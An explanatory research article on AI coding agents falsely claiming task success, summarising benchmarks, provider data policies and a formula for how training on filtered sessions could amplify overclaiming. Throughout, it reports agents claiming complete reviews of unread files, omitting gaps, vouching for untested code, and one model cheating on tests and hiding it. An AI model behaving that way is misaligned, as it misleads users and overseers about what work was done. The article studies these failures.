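# False claims of task success by AI agents, and whether training on accepted sessions amplifies them

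## What a premature success claim is, and how a session becomes training data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A coding agent, for example, searches and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and ends with a written report to the person who requested the work. A premature success claim, or overclaim, is a statement by the agent that it has finished the work, checked it or got it working when the evidence available to it does not support that. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) now score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

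Developers may also train later models on records of earlier models' sessions. If they keep the sessions that look successful, and judge success by the agent's own report, the user's silence or a quick test, false claims can end up among the training examples. There are three competing views of the effect. One is that each round of training strengthens the habit of falsely claiming success. Another is that users catch the false claims and their reactions weaken the habit. The third is that the habit comes mainly from the rewards in reinforcement learning, and training on past sessions matters little.

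This section uses an invented coding session to define its terms. A developer has changed the arguments that a function takes and asks an agent to update the twelve places in the code that call it. The agent's search lists all twelve. It edits eight, runs a test file that covers three of those eight, gets three passes, and reports, "Done, all tests pass."

The task has failed, because four callers still use the old arguments and will break when they run. That would be so whatever the agent wrote at the end. It could have written "I updated eight of the twelve and tested three; four remain", which is an honest failure report: a statement that it did not finish the task, or could not confirm it. What it actually wrote makes the session a false success, one in which the agent claims completion and the real end state shows failure. The code is identical in both versions, and only the last message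 differs. (The words "all tests pass" are even true of the tests that the agent ran. It is "Done" that the search results contradict.)

Failing a task and misreporting the result are separate, so overclaiming can be measured by two different rates. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 20 and reports 10 of those failures as successes. Its overclaim rate among failures is 50%, and its overall overclaim rate, the share of all tasks that it fails but reports as successes, is 10%. If a better model fails only 10 of the 100 tasks and reports 7 of them as successes, its overall rate is lower, at 7%, but its rate among failures is higher, at 70%. Users of the better model get fewer false reports but are less likely to be told when it fails.

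### Two ways of defining an overclaim

Under one definition, from Smyth and colleagues, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, then used the tool results to determine which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the results contained even one line unique to it. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions (the agent disclosed the gap), omissions (it didn't mention the gap) and explicit overclaims (it claimed a full review). The label does not depend on whether the review's conclusions were correct.

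The other definition compares the agent's report with the final state of the environment. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) applies it to tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks where a program checks whether the database ended up as the task required. Advani searched the closing messages of failed sessions for completion language and admissions of failure. Sessions with only completion language were classed as false successes, those with only an admission as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous. This rule agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 sessions.

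The two definitions often agree, as they do on the twelve callers. They disagree if the four untouched callers happen to go through a wrapper that already accepts the new arguments. Nothing breaks, so a check of the end state finds success, but an agent that wrote "I updated all twelve" without ever looking at the wrapper has still overclaimed, as its transcript shows. They can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the request was to update every caller, and the agent edited all twelve that its search found, ran the full test suite, saw it pass and reported success. If a thirteenth caller that no search would find crashes next week, the report is a false success judged by the end state, but an honest mistake judged by the transcript.

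Cases of the wrapper type occur in practice. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which a session earns full reward although the agent skipped required checks or fabricated communications. Cao and colleagues found procedural violations of some kind in 27–78% of the successes that the benchmark reported. A developer who could verify every end state perfectly would reject all false successes but still let some overclaims into the training data.

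### From one session to the next model

The route from the developer's screen to a new model has five stages.

The first step is to log the session, also called a trace, which is the record of one piece of agent work: the request, messages, tool calls, tool results and final report. In the example, a full log contains everything needed to refute the claim: a search result with twelve hits, eight edits, and a test run that covers three callers.

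The labelling stage attaches a verdict, or label, to the session's record. The label may come from a user's rating, a test result, a rule that looks for complaints, or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to decide whether another model's session succeeded. It is possible that nobody ever checks the label against the code.

A success filter is any rule for deciding which sessions count as successful and may go into training. An accepted session is one that passed the filter, whether or not the agent did the task. The filter's pass rate is the share of sessions of a given kind that it accepts, so the same filter can have quite different pass rates for false successes and honest failure reports.

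Training can then take either of two forms, and they treat a rejected session very differently.

Fine-tuning on accepted sessions trains the model to imitate the agent's side of the record. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, training raises the probability the model gives that token, given everything before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | preceding context) over these tokens in all accepted sessions. If the example session is accepted, the model is trained to write "Done, all tests pass." after a request for twelve updates followed by eight edits and three passing tests. A rejected session adds no terms to the sum, so training neither reinforces its good edits nor directly makes its mistakes less likely.

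Reinforcement learning from user signals also trains on rejected sessions. The developer converts what users do (accepting an edit, complaining, giving a thumbs-down) into a reward r and compares it with a baseline b, often the average reward for similar sessions. The update to the model is proportional to (r − b) times the gradient of the log-probability of what the agent wrote, so everything the agent wrote in the session becomes more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. Fine-tuning a model on its own accepted sessions is the special case in which the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, with no baseline. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs this kind of reinforcement learning on its live users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

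A rejection therefore has a stronger effect in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, and it can penalize honest reporting. If the filter rejects the honest version of the twelve-callers session, fine-tuning only leaves the honest sentence out of the training data, while reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to produce it. Smyth and colleagues raise this possibility for graders that score a claim of completeness above a disclosure of partial work, though they did not test it. They also note that agent training often gives one reward to a whole session, in which case eight sound edits and one false sentence become more or less likely together.

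In the last stage, the developer releases a successor, which is a model or checkpoint trained partly on accepted sessions of an earlier one. Users' sessions with the successor go into the next log, so any change in how it reports its work, whether more or less accurate, alters the material for the next round of training.

### Three kinds of success filter

The simplest filter relies on the agent's own report, either its final message or a status field it fills in. In the example, this filter finds "Done" and accepts the session, but it would reject the honest version with the same eight edits. Such a field can be uninformative. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in the published runs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the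 outcome, and excluded both from the analysis of self-assessment. A developer who filtered on that field would have accepted every session those two designs finished.

A filter based on user silence accepts a session unless the user objects, reverts the change or asks again, so it can catch only problems the user notices before the record closes. Here the developer reads "Done, all tests pass" and commits the code. When one of the four old callers crashes two days later, she fixes it by hand or opens a new session, and the original record stays clean. The honest report would have drawn an immediate reply ("then do the other four"). A filter that treats further requests as dissatisfaction would count that reply against the session, while one that checks the session after the exchange ends would find twelve updated callers and accept a real success. The result of filtering on silence therefore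 depends heavily on how long the filter waits and how it classifies follow-ups.

A shallow automated check evaluates only the code, not the message. It might confirm that the program compiles, or that the last test command ended without errors. Coding agents routinely produce this signal. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* described the model behind its first Codex agent as able to run tests repeatedly until they pass. In the example, the test file covers three callers, and all three pass. They would also have passed if the agent had updated only those three. The version with an honest report passes too, because its code is the same, so the check does not by itself favor the false report. Any bias toward false reports must have another source, such as differences in the work that usually accompanies each kind of report.

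An LLM judge can resemble any of these, depending on what the developer gives it. If it gets only the final message, it relies on the agent's own report. The whole transcript also includes the twelve search hits and the eight edits, but the judge may not compare them.

### Which coding sessions developers may train on

Whether the twelve-callers session can become training data depends mostly on the account used for it. OpenAI publishes its rules for coding agents in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic in *Data usage*, GitHub in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), and Cursor in *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

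| Provider and agent | Personal accounts | How a user keeps sessions out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Codex | OpenAI may train on content | Opt out in the data controls | No training by default |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Anthropic trains on sessions when the user's setting allows it | Switch the setting off | No training unless the customer chooses to provide data |
| GitHub, Copilot | GitHub trains on interaction data from 24 April 2026 | Opt out in the privacy settings | Outside the programme |
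| Cursor | Cursor may train when Privacy Mode is off | Switch Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

The Cursor entry for teams comes from the company's help page, *Privacy and data*. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones para entrenar* (2026) reviewed the official help pages in late November 2026 and found the same division between personal and business accounts at OpenAI, and the same choice for Claude Code users on personal plans.

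The opt-outs have exceptions, and several involve the signals that a success filter might use. If a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic may also train on thumbs ratings, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). But its data policy rules out training on answers to the survey that asks Claude Code users how the session is going, and on transcripts that users share through that survey. GitHub includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you" in the data it may collect. It adds that earlier training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates, which measure how often users accept suggestions, not whether the code works. The code editor Zed, by contrast, stores a conversation only if the user rates a response.

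A provider can also change its terms for users who have already opted out. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its access tier for vetted security specialists, that from 29 November it would train on their personal-account sessions even if the training setting was off. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, quotes the email, which exempts business customers. After protests, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out but didn't explain how it would work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Individuals can access Daybreak Blue through Codex, so the change covers coding sessions.

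Which parts of an eligible session the developer may keep also matters, because the evidence against a false claim is in the tool results. Anthropic includes the whole conversation but leaves out raw content from connectors, the links to outside tools and data, unless someone copies it into the chat. If the tests in the example had run through a connector, the training record could include "all tests pass" without the output showing that there were three. OpenAI has a separate Codex control for training on "full environments", presumably the files and machine state in which the agent worked. Without those, a developer could not run the tests that the agent skipped.

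All of this concerns permission to train on user data. OpenAI, at least, does use such data, relying on anonymised user data for part of its training process, as Scripps News reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* in September 2026. OpenAI describes an effort to reduce personal information in its training datasets, but none of the four companies' data policies explains how the company selects sessions, whether it applies a success filter, or what share of the training data the sessions make up. The policies also don't specify whether the companies keep a session that ends in an honest "four remain" as a good example, score it as a failure or throw it away.

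## How often agents claim unfinished work is finished

The most detailed controlled measurement of how often agents make false reports is OverclaimBench, the file-review test that Smyth and colleagues built. They ran twelve models through it 1,140 times and compared what each agent said it had read with what it had opened.

The test has five tasks. In two, the agent works with documents, either turning a software team's backlog (519 documents) into a planning brief or vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three use code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service (221 files). In every task, the agent writes a one-page brief and is asked to state how it scoped the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud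 alarm with its response switched off.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, the command-line programs that supply a model's tools and prompts and manage its context. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, for example, and OpenAI's in Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, also ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. All the tasks were feasible, with no broken tools or missing files. Even the largest collection fit in every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and filled only 76% of the smallest.

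A file counts as opened if even one line unique to it reaches the agent, whether through a direct read, a search or a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts and gives part of the work). Under this lenient rule, an agent that skims every file and claims a full review never counts as overclaiming. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

### What agents reported about incomplete reviews

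Even under this rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those (52.8%) the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 (27.5%) it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 152 (19.6%) it admitted it hadn't opened everything. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups "misleading", which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of the 774 runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim, share of incomplete | Misleading, share of incomplete |
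|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 65.0% |
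| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 82.5% |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gap, either admitting it or denying it. Strictly, only explicit false claims are overclaims, which puts the rate at 52.8%. The 80.4% figure also counts omissions, which assumes that a reader would take silence to mean full coverage.

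Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent may reasonably work by targeted search, and a brief that lists what the agent covered can be entirely accurate. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", although 85 of them had never entered its context. But the prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, so the answer was poor because it did not mention that 85 files were unread.

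In two runs of the same release check, Claude Opus 5 opened similar numbers of files but described its coverage differently. In one, it opened 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, adding "not a sample". In the other, it opened 167 and reported that it had read about 100 in full and searched the rest for particular patterns. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Across the benchmark, agents that had seen under 10% of the material were roughly as likely to claim full coverage as agents that had seen almost everything.

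The sorting depends on an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which classified each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that human readers would agree with it. A program counts the unopened files from the transcript, so that figure doesn't depend on the judge.

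These figures exclude some false claims. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified it. Its reports in those runs also stated that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one without any. The benchmark would miss a report like this because the coverage rule counts overclaims only for files the agent hasn't opened.

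### What the unread files cost

Explicit overclaims went with worse reviews. Each planted defect in each run counts as one check:

| What the agent did | Defects missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened, didn't mention it | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

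Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of reviews that opened everything. The false claim is unlikely to have caused the misses, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. But a user who believes the claim will see no need to look again.

Admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were also hardest to spot. The pooled figure in the last row, which seems to count against honest agents, therefore reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the agent's honesty. Even so, a developer who pooled tasks in the same way and kept the reviews that found the most defects could end up with more false claims of completeness than admissions.

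### When agents must delegate

If agents overclaim because the reading is long and tedious, splitting it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this on three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. The prompt required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600, but was otherwise the same.

Delegation improved the work. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports, counting omissions as well as explicit claims, fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Among incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so an agent that had left files unread was less likely to disclose it.

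When agents had to delegate to subagents, the share of incomplete reviews with explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share with omissions roughly doubled, from 20% to 44%. The increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models. The GPT-5.6 models' rate was already above 90% without subagents and stayed there. Some per-model figures are based on very few cases. Claude Opus 5, for example, had only six incomplete reviews when it had to delegate.

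One possible reason is that the main agent doesn't see which files a subagent skipped and repeats the subagent's account. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The experiment didn't separate false claims that started with a subagent from those that started with the main agent.

### How far the rates carry beyond file review

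The researchers designed the tasks to bring out the behaviour. Simpler collections did not reliably produce it, so they used larger ones, with nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread across several connected files. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They warn against applying the rates to agentic work in general. Repeating each task twenty times shows how much an agent's behaviour varies on that task, but five tasks are a small sample of what people ask agents to do.

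The 52.8% rate is for long reviews chosen because agents tend to cut them short. A developer whose users mostly ask for small edits would probably see a lower rate. False reports also appear in real user sessions, so the tuning did not create the behaviour. The models may also have recognised the tasks as tests. Smyth and colleagues reason that, if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the measured rates are too low.

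### False claims in robot control and agent building

Two other benchmarks recorded agents' claims of success in quite different work. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. The agent works from camera images and feedback on the robot's movements. It can end the attempt by calling a function that takes a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. A hidden program checks the physical result, and the agent never sees whether it passed.

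They tested nine combinations of model and harness, with 75 attempts each. Their detailed analysis covers GPT-6 Astra in one harness and Claude Opus 5 in two.

| Set-up | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, the researchers' harness | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |
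| All nine set-ups | 491 | 74 (15.1%) | 72 | 345 |

The last column makes the percentages harder to interpret. In these three set-ups, every attempt without a claim ended because the agent had used up its tool calls or its simulated time. What it would have reported is unknown, so the percentages may be too low. Across all nine set-ups, agents claimed success in 74 of the 146 failed attempts in which they gave a verdict, or about half. That figure is probably too high, because an agent that can see it has failed has a reason to keep trying until it reaches a limit, whereas one that wrongly believes it has succeeded stops and reports success.

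Agents were nevertheless much more likely to claim success after failing than to report failure after succeeding. When they succeeded and gave a verdict, they wrongly reported failure in only 2 of 175 cases. A filter that relied on the agent's own claim would therefore lose almost no successes to false reports of failure, but it would accept half of the failures that came with a verdict.

These count as false successes, like those Advani found on tau2-bench and AppWorld, because the agent's claim is checked against the end state. Many of them may be honest mistakes. For example, an agent might misjudge from a camera image whether a mug is hanging on its hook. Its transcript may contain nothing that contradicts its claim, whereas an OverclaimBench overclaim is always contradicted by something in the transcript.

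*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building other agents. The coding agent, called the builder, receives a written requirement and a few example cases, and can submit versions for feedback. The researchers then freeze the builder's final submission and test it on new cases. They ran five models as builders on 25 tasks in three groups: creating an agent from scratch, adding features to an existing one, and improving one against a measurable target.

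For the first and third groups, the researchers compared the builder's final report with its own record of what it ran, what it delivered and what feedback it received. AI tools proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them. Of the 61 final reports, 40 said the work was complete, and 9 of those conflicted with the record. The other 21 admitted that the work was partly complete or had failed, and none conflicted with the record. Part of this difference is expected, because a report that claims less has fewer claims that could be false. But a report that admits failure can still make false statements about what did work, and Wang and colleagues found none.

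In four of the nine cases, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 described a web-research agent as complete and validated, and said all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the feedback had shown a score of 5 for both example cases and no matching citations.

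Nine in 40 is much lower than OverclaimBench's rate, mainly because the standard differs. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as false just because the delivered agent failed on new cases the builder had never seen. If they had, the number would be far higher. Of the 50 runs that created an agent from scratch, only three scored above 50 out of 100 on the new cases, yet 23 builders reported completion. So at least 20 of those 23 delivered an agent that scored 50 or less, and the record contradicts only six of them. The rest may have believed what they wrote, having tested on examples that covered a small part of the requirement.

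The agents that the builders delivered also made false claims. In the feature-adding tasks, 13 of the 33 agents reported at least one outcome that their own logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, when the log showed that it had never applied it locally. All 33 agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the count reflects that model's behavior as well as the builders' code.

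### Whether newer models overclaim more

OverclaimBench tested only one generation of each company's models, so it can't show whether each new version makes more false claims than the last, as one might expect if training on accepted sessions amplified them. Smyth and colleagues did compare stronger and weaker models within a generation. They found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review was misleading, in either the Claude or the GPT family.

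The companies compare their own models across versions, but mostly on broader or different behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI tested the model on coding tasks taken from its own employees' work and found more misaligned behaviour overall than in earlier deployments, though the absolute number was still low. Overclaiming success is only one kind of misaligned behaviour, so the total could rise because the agent deletes more files without permission, even if its reports are as accurate as before.

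Figures from different system cards also can't be compared directly unless they cover the same behaviours, scored in the same way, on similar tasks. OpenAI describes its coding test as "resampling internal traffic" in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* and as a "deployment simulation" of that traffic in the later card.

Anthropic's comparisons raise the same difficulty. Anthropic puts overall misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 close to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but the system prompt in that test asks the model to assert things it knows to be false. No one asked the agents in OverclaimBench to lie. The score for false completion claims in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be closer evidence, provided an older model had taken the same test.

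METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that models overclaim, and documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, according to Smyth and colleagues. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR later recorded the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to hide what it had done. Cheating is related to false claims of success, but an agent can leave half its files unread and claim otherwise without cheating on any test.

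OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI reduced these claims in o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In 2026, the later GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The training and the test involve different situations, so these results don't show that the earlier problem returned. An agent can learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it stopped reading files partway through a review.

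In the robot benchmark, two OpenAI models attempted the same tasks, but their counts of false success claims are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol made 9 in 75 attempts and the newer GPT-6 Astra made 3. Sol ran in the researchers' harness and Astra in Codex, and Sol ran out of tool calls in 52 of its attempts, mostly before it could claim anything. Astra also failed far less often, so it had fewer chances to make a false claim. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, but their counts of contradicted reports combine results from different builders, so they can't be used to compare the two models.

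### Why a change between versions doesn't identify the cause

If someone found a clear rise in the overclaim rate among failures from one version to the next, at least four things other than training on accepted sessions could explain it.

The rate of false claims may have risen because the mix of failed tasks changed. This can happen even when models are no more likely to overclaim on a given kind of task. For example, an older and a newer model might both claim success in 30% of their failures on easy tasks and 60% of their failures on hard ones. If the older model fails 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, it makes 6 + 12 = 18 false claims in 40 failures, or 45%. If the newer model fails only 10 of the easy tasks and the same 20 hard ones, it makes 3 + 12 = 15 false claims in 30 failures, or 50%.

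The definition may also have changed. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-terra is among the more truthful models if only explicit claims count, but among the least truthful if omissions count too. A card that adopted the broader definition would report a jump even if the model had not changed.

The results also depend on the harness. In the delegation experiment, adding a single instruction changed the misleading share by 13 percentage points with the same models. Companies add such instructions themselves. According to a public bug report cited by Smyth and colleagues, the version of Claude Code they used had a built-in instruction telling Opus 5, and no other model, not to call subagents unless the user asks. In their main runs, Opus 5 never delegated, while Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100. Hosting can matter too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects through one provider and 42% through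 another.

Finally, companies change many parts of training between versions. A new version may have a new base model, new reinforcement-learning tasks and graders, and new examples written by people, perhaps alongside accepted sessions in a share that the companies don't disclose. A higher rate of false claims in the next model would therefore be equally consistent with accepted sessions amplifying the habit and with new rewards producing it. A lower rate could come from users' complaints, from deliberate honesty training like OpenAI's after o3, or from a harness that makes the agent check its file list before it reports.

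## The case that filtering for success amplifies false claims

The case for amplification rests on how a success filter works, because comparing one released model with the next can't show whether training on accepted sessions raises the overclaim rate. A filter that can't check the work has to rely on the agent's report. Among failed sessions, it will tend to accept those where the agent claims success and reject those where the agent admits failure. The next model's training data then includes many examples of failed work followed by "Done" and few of failed work followed by an admission.

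Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an evaluator that accepts a claim of success without checking the records gives credit for the claim itself, and that a model trained on its verdicts may learn to make more such claims. One of their cases, from a real coding session, would pass most simple filters. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed.

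Yang and colleagues did not test whether rewards cause such reports, and they list the question as future work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, offers a similar explanation for its findings. It suggests that reward signals may favour completion-oriented responses because honest self-reporting is harder to measure, but it does not test this either.

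### When the filter has no access to the work

In the extreme case, the filter uses only the final message. A true success and a false success can end with identical messages, and the filter must then accept both at the same rate. It can only accept them more often or less often than an honest report of failure.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the outputs people prefer when they compare pairs. In the paper's simplest example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then a software toolkit, and the person judging it sees only the log. If the toolkit installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent has suppressed error messages. A log that doesn't mention the toolkit could therefore mean that the agent skipped the step or that it hid a failure.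 If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers the silent log to the one with an error, and the agent learns to hide errors. If she is suspicious enough, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. In the paper's simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

Their general theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator observes. If pleasing the evaluator and getting the best real results require different behaviour, an agent that pleases the evaluator as much as possible must show at least one of two faults, compared with an agent that gets the best real results. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates its results by more, and so prefers it. In "overjustification", the agent sacrifices real results to keep the evaluator from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with detail the evaluator would rather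 not read.

The theorem supports the amplification argument only by analogy, because it describes the best policy under unlimited human comparisons, whereas a model fine-tuned on accepted sessions imitates those sessions. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that tell the evaluator how the work went, as a coding agent does in its final report, though they mention this as an additional problem.

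### The selection formula

The effect of a filter is easy to calculate. Let s, f and h be the shares of a model's sessions that end in true success, false success and an honest failure report, so that s + f + h = 1. Let a_s, a_f and a_h be the filter's pass rates for each kind. The average pass rate is

A = s × a_s + f × a_f + h × a_h

and the shares among accepted sessions are

s′ = s × a_s / A,  f′ = f × a_f / A,  h′ = h × a_h / A.

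Dividing f′ by h′ removes A:

f′ / h′ = (f / h) × (a_f / a_h).

So each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of false claims to honest failure reports by a_f / a_h. If the filter accepts false claims seven times as often as honest failure reports, the ratio rises sevenfold per round, however many true successes there are. This ratio determines the overclaim rate among failures, f / (f + h).

The overall overclaim rate, f, grows only if a_f is greater than A, the average pass rate. When true successes are common and pass easily, A is high, so the filter can lower f and give users fewer false reports, even as it makes the agent less likely to admit a failure.

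The formula describes standard training methods in an idealised form. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that fine-tuning a model on its own positively rewarded outputs fits a distribution proportional to each output's old probability times its reward. Self-training methods such as STaR and ReST follow this pattern. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for an older reinforcement-learning method: in any given situation, an action's new probability is its old probability times its expected return, divided by the average return. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected return is the pass rate.

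The filter acts on behaviour the model already has, so it doesn't have to teach the model anything new. Incomplete test suites for code have a similar effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that three unrelated base models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training, and that the incomplete tests then selected those outputs for reward.

### A two-round example

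In this illustrative example, a model succeeds in 60% of its sessions, falsely claims success in 16% and honestly reports failure in 24%, so its overclaim rate among failures is 40%. Smyth and colleagues found explicit false claims in 10% to 74% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model, so 40% is not extreme. The example's filter accepts 95% of true successes, 70% of false successes and 10% of honest failure reports.

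Out of 1,000 sessions, the filter accepts 570 true successes, 112 false successes and 24 honest failure reports, or 706 in all. These make up about 80.7%, 15.9% and 3.4% of the accepted sessions. False successes are 112 of the 136 accepted failures, so the overclaim rate among failures rises from 40% to 82%. The overclaim rate across all sessions barely changes, from 16% to 15.9%, because the filter accepts 70% of false successes, almost the same as the 70.6% it accepts overall.

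The effect of training on the accepted sessions depends on whether the next model also gets better at the tasks. If it reproduces the whole accepted mix, it truly succeeds in 81% of its sessions. But seeing more successes may not make it more capable. If its true success rate stays at 60%, it still fails in 40% of sessions and reports success in 82% of those failures. The table shows both cases through a second round with the same filter.

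| Model | True success | False success (overall overclaim rate) | Honest failure report | Overclaim rate among failures | Sessions the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 40% | 70.6% |
| *Successor reproduces the whole accepted mix* | | | | | |
| After one round | 80.7% | 15.9% | 3.4% | 82% | 88.1% |
| After two rounds | 87.0% | 12.6% | 0.4% | 97% | 91.5% |
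| *True success stays at 60%* | | | | | |
| After one round | 60.0% | 32.9% | 7.1% | 82% | 80.8% |
| After two rounds | 60.0% | 38.8% | 1.2% | 97% | 84.3% |

Under both assumptions, the model reports 97% of its failures as successes after two rounds. But the overall rate falls to 12.6% under one assumption and more than doubles, to 38.8%, under the other. A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement in both cases, even when the model completes no more tasks than before.

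The size of the effect depends on the pass rates, which are invented here. If the filter accepted false successes only twice as often as honest failure reports, the overclaim rate among failures would rise from 40% to 57% and then to 73%. If it accepted both equally often, the rate would not change. The gap between the two pass rates in real filters has to be measured.

Being stricter with all failures doesn't help by itself. If the filter accepts only 7% of false successes and 1% of honest failure reports, failures make up just 2.3% of the accepted sessions, but 82% of those failures are still false successes. The successor would have very few examples of failure to learn from, which might weaken the effect in practice. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the model learns the right proportions however rare the examples are.

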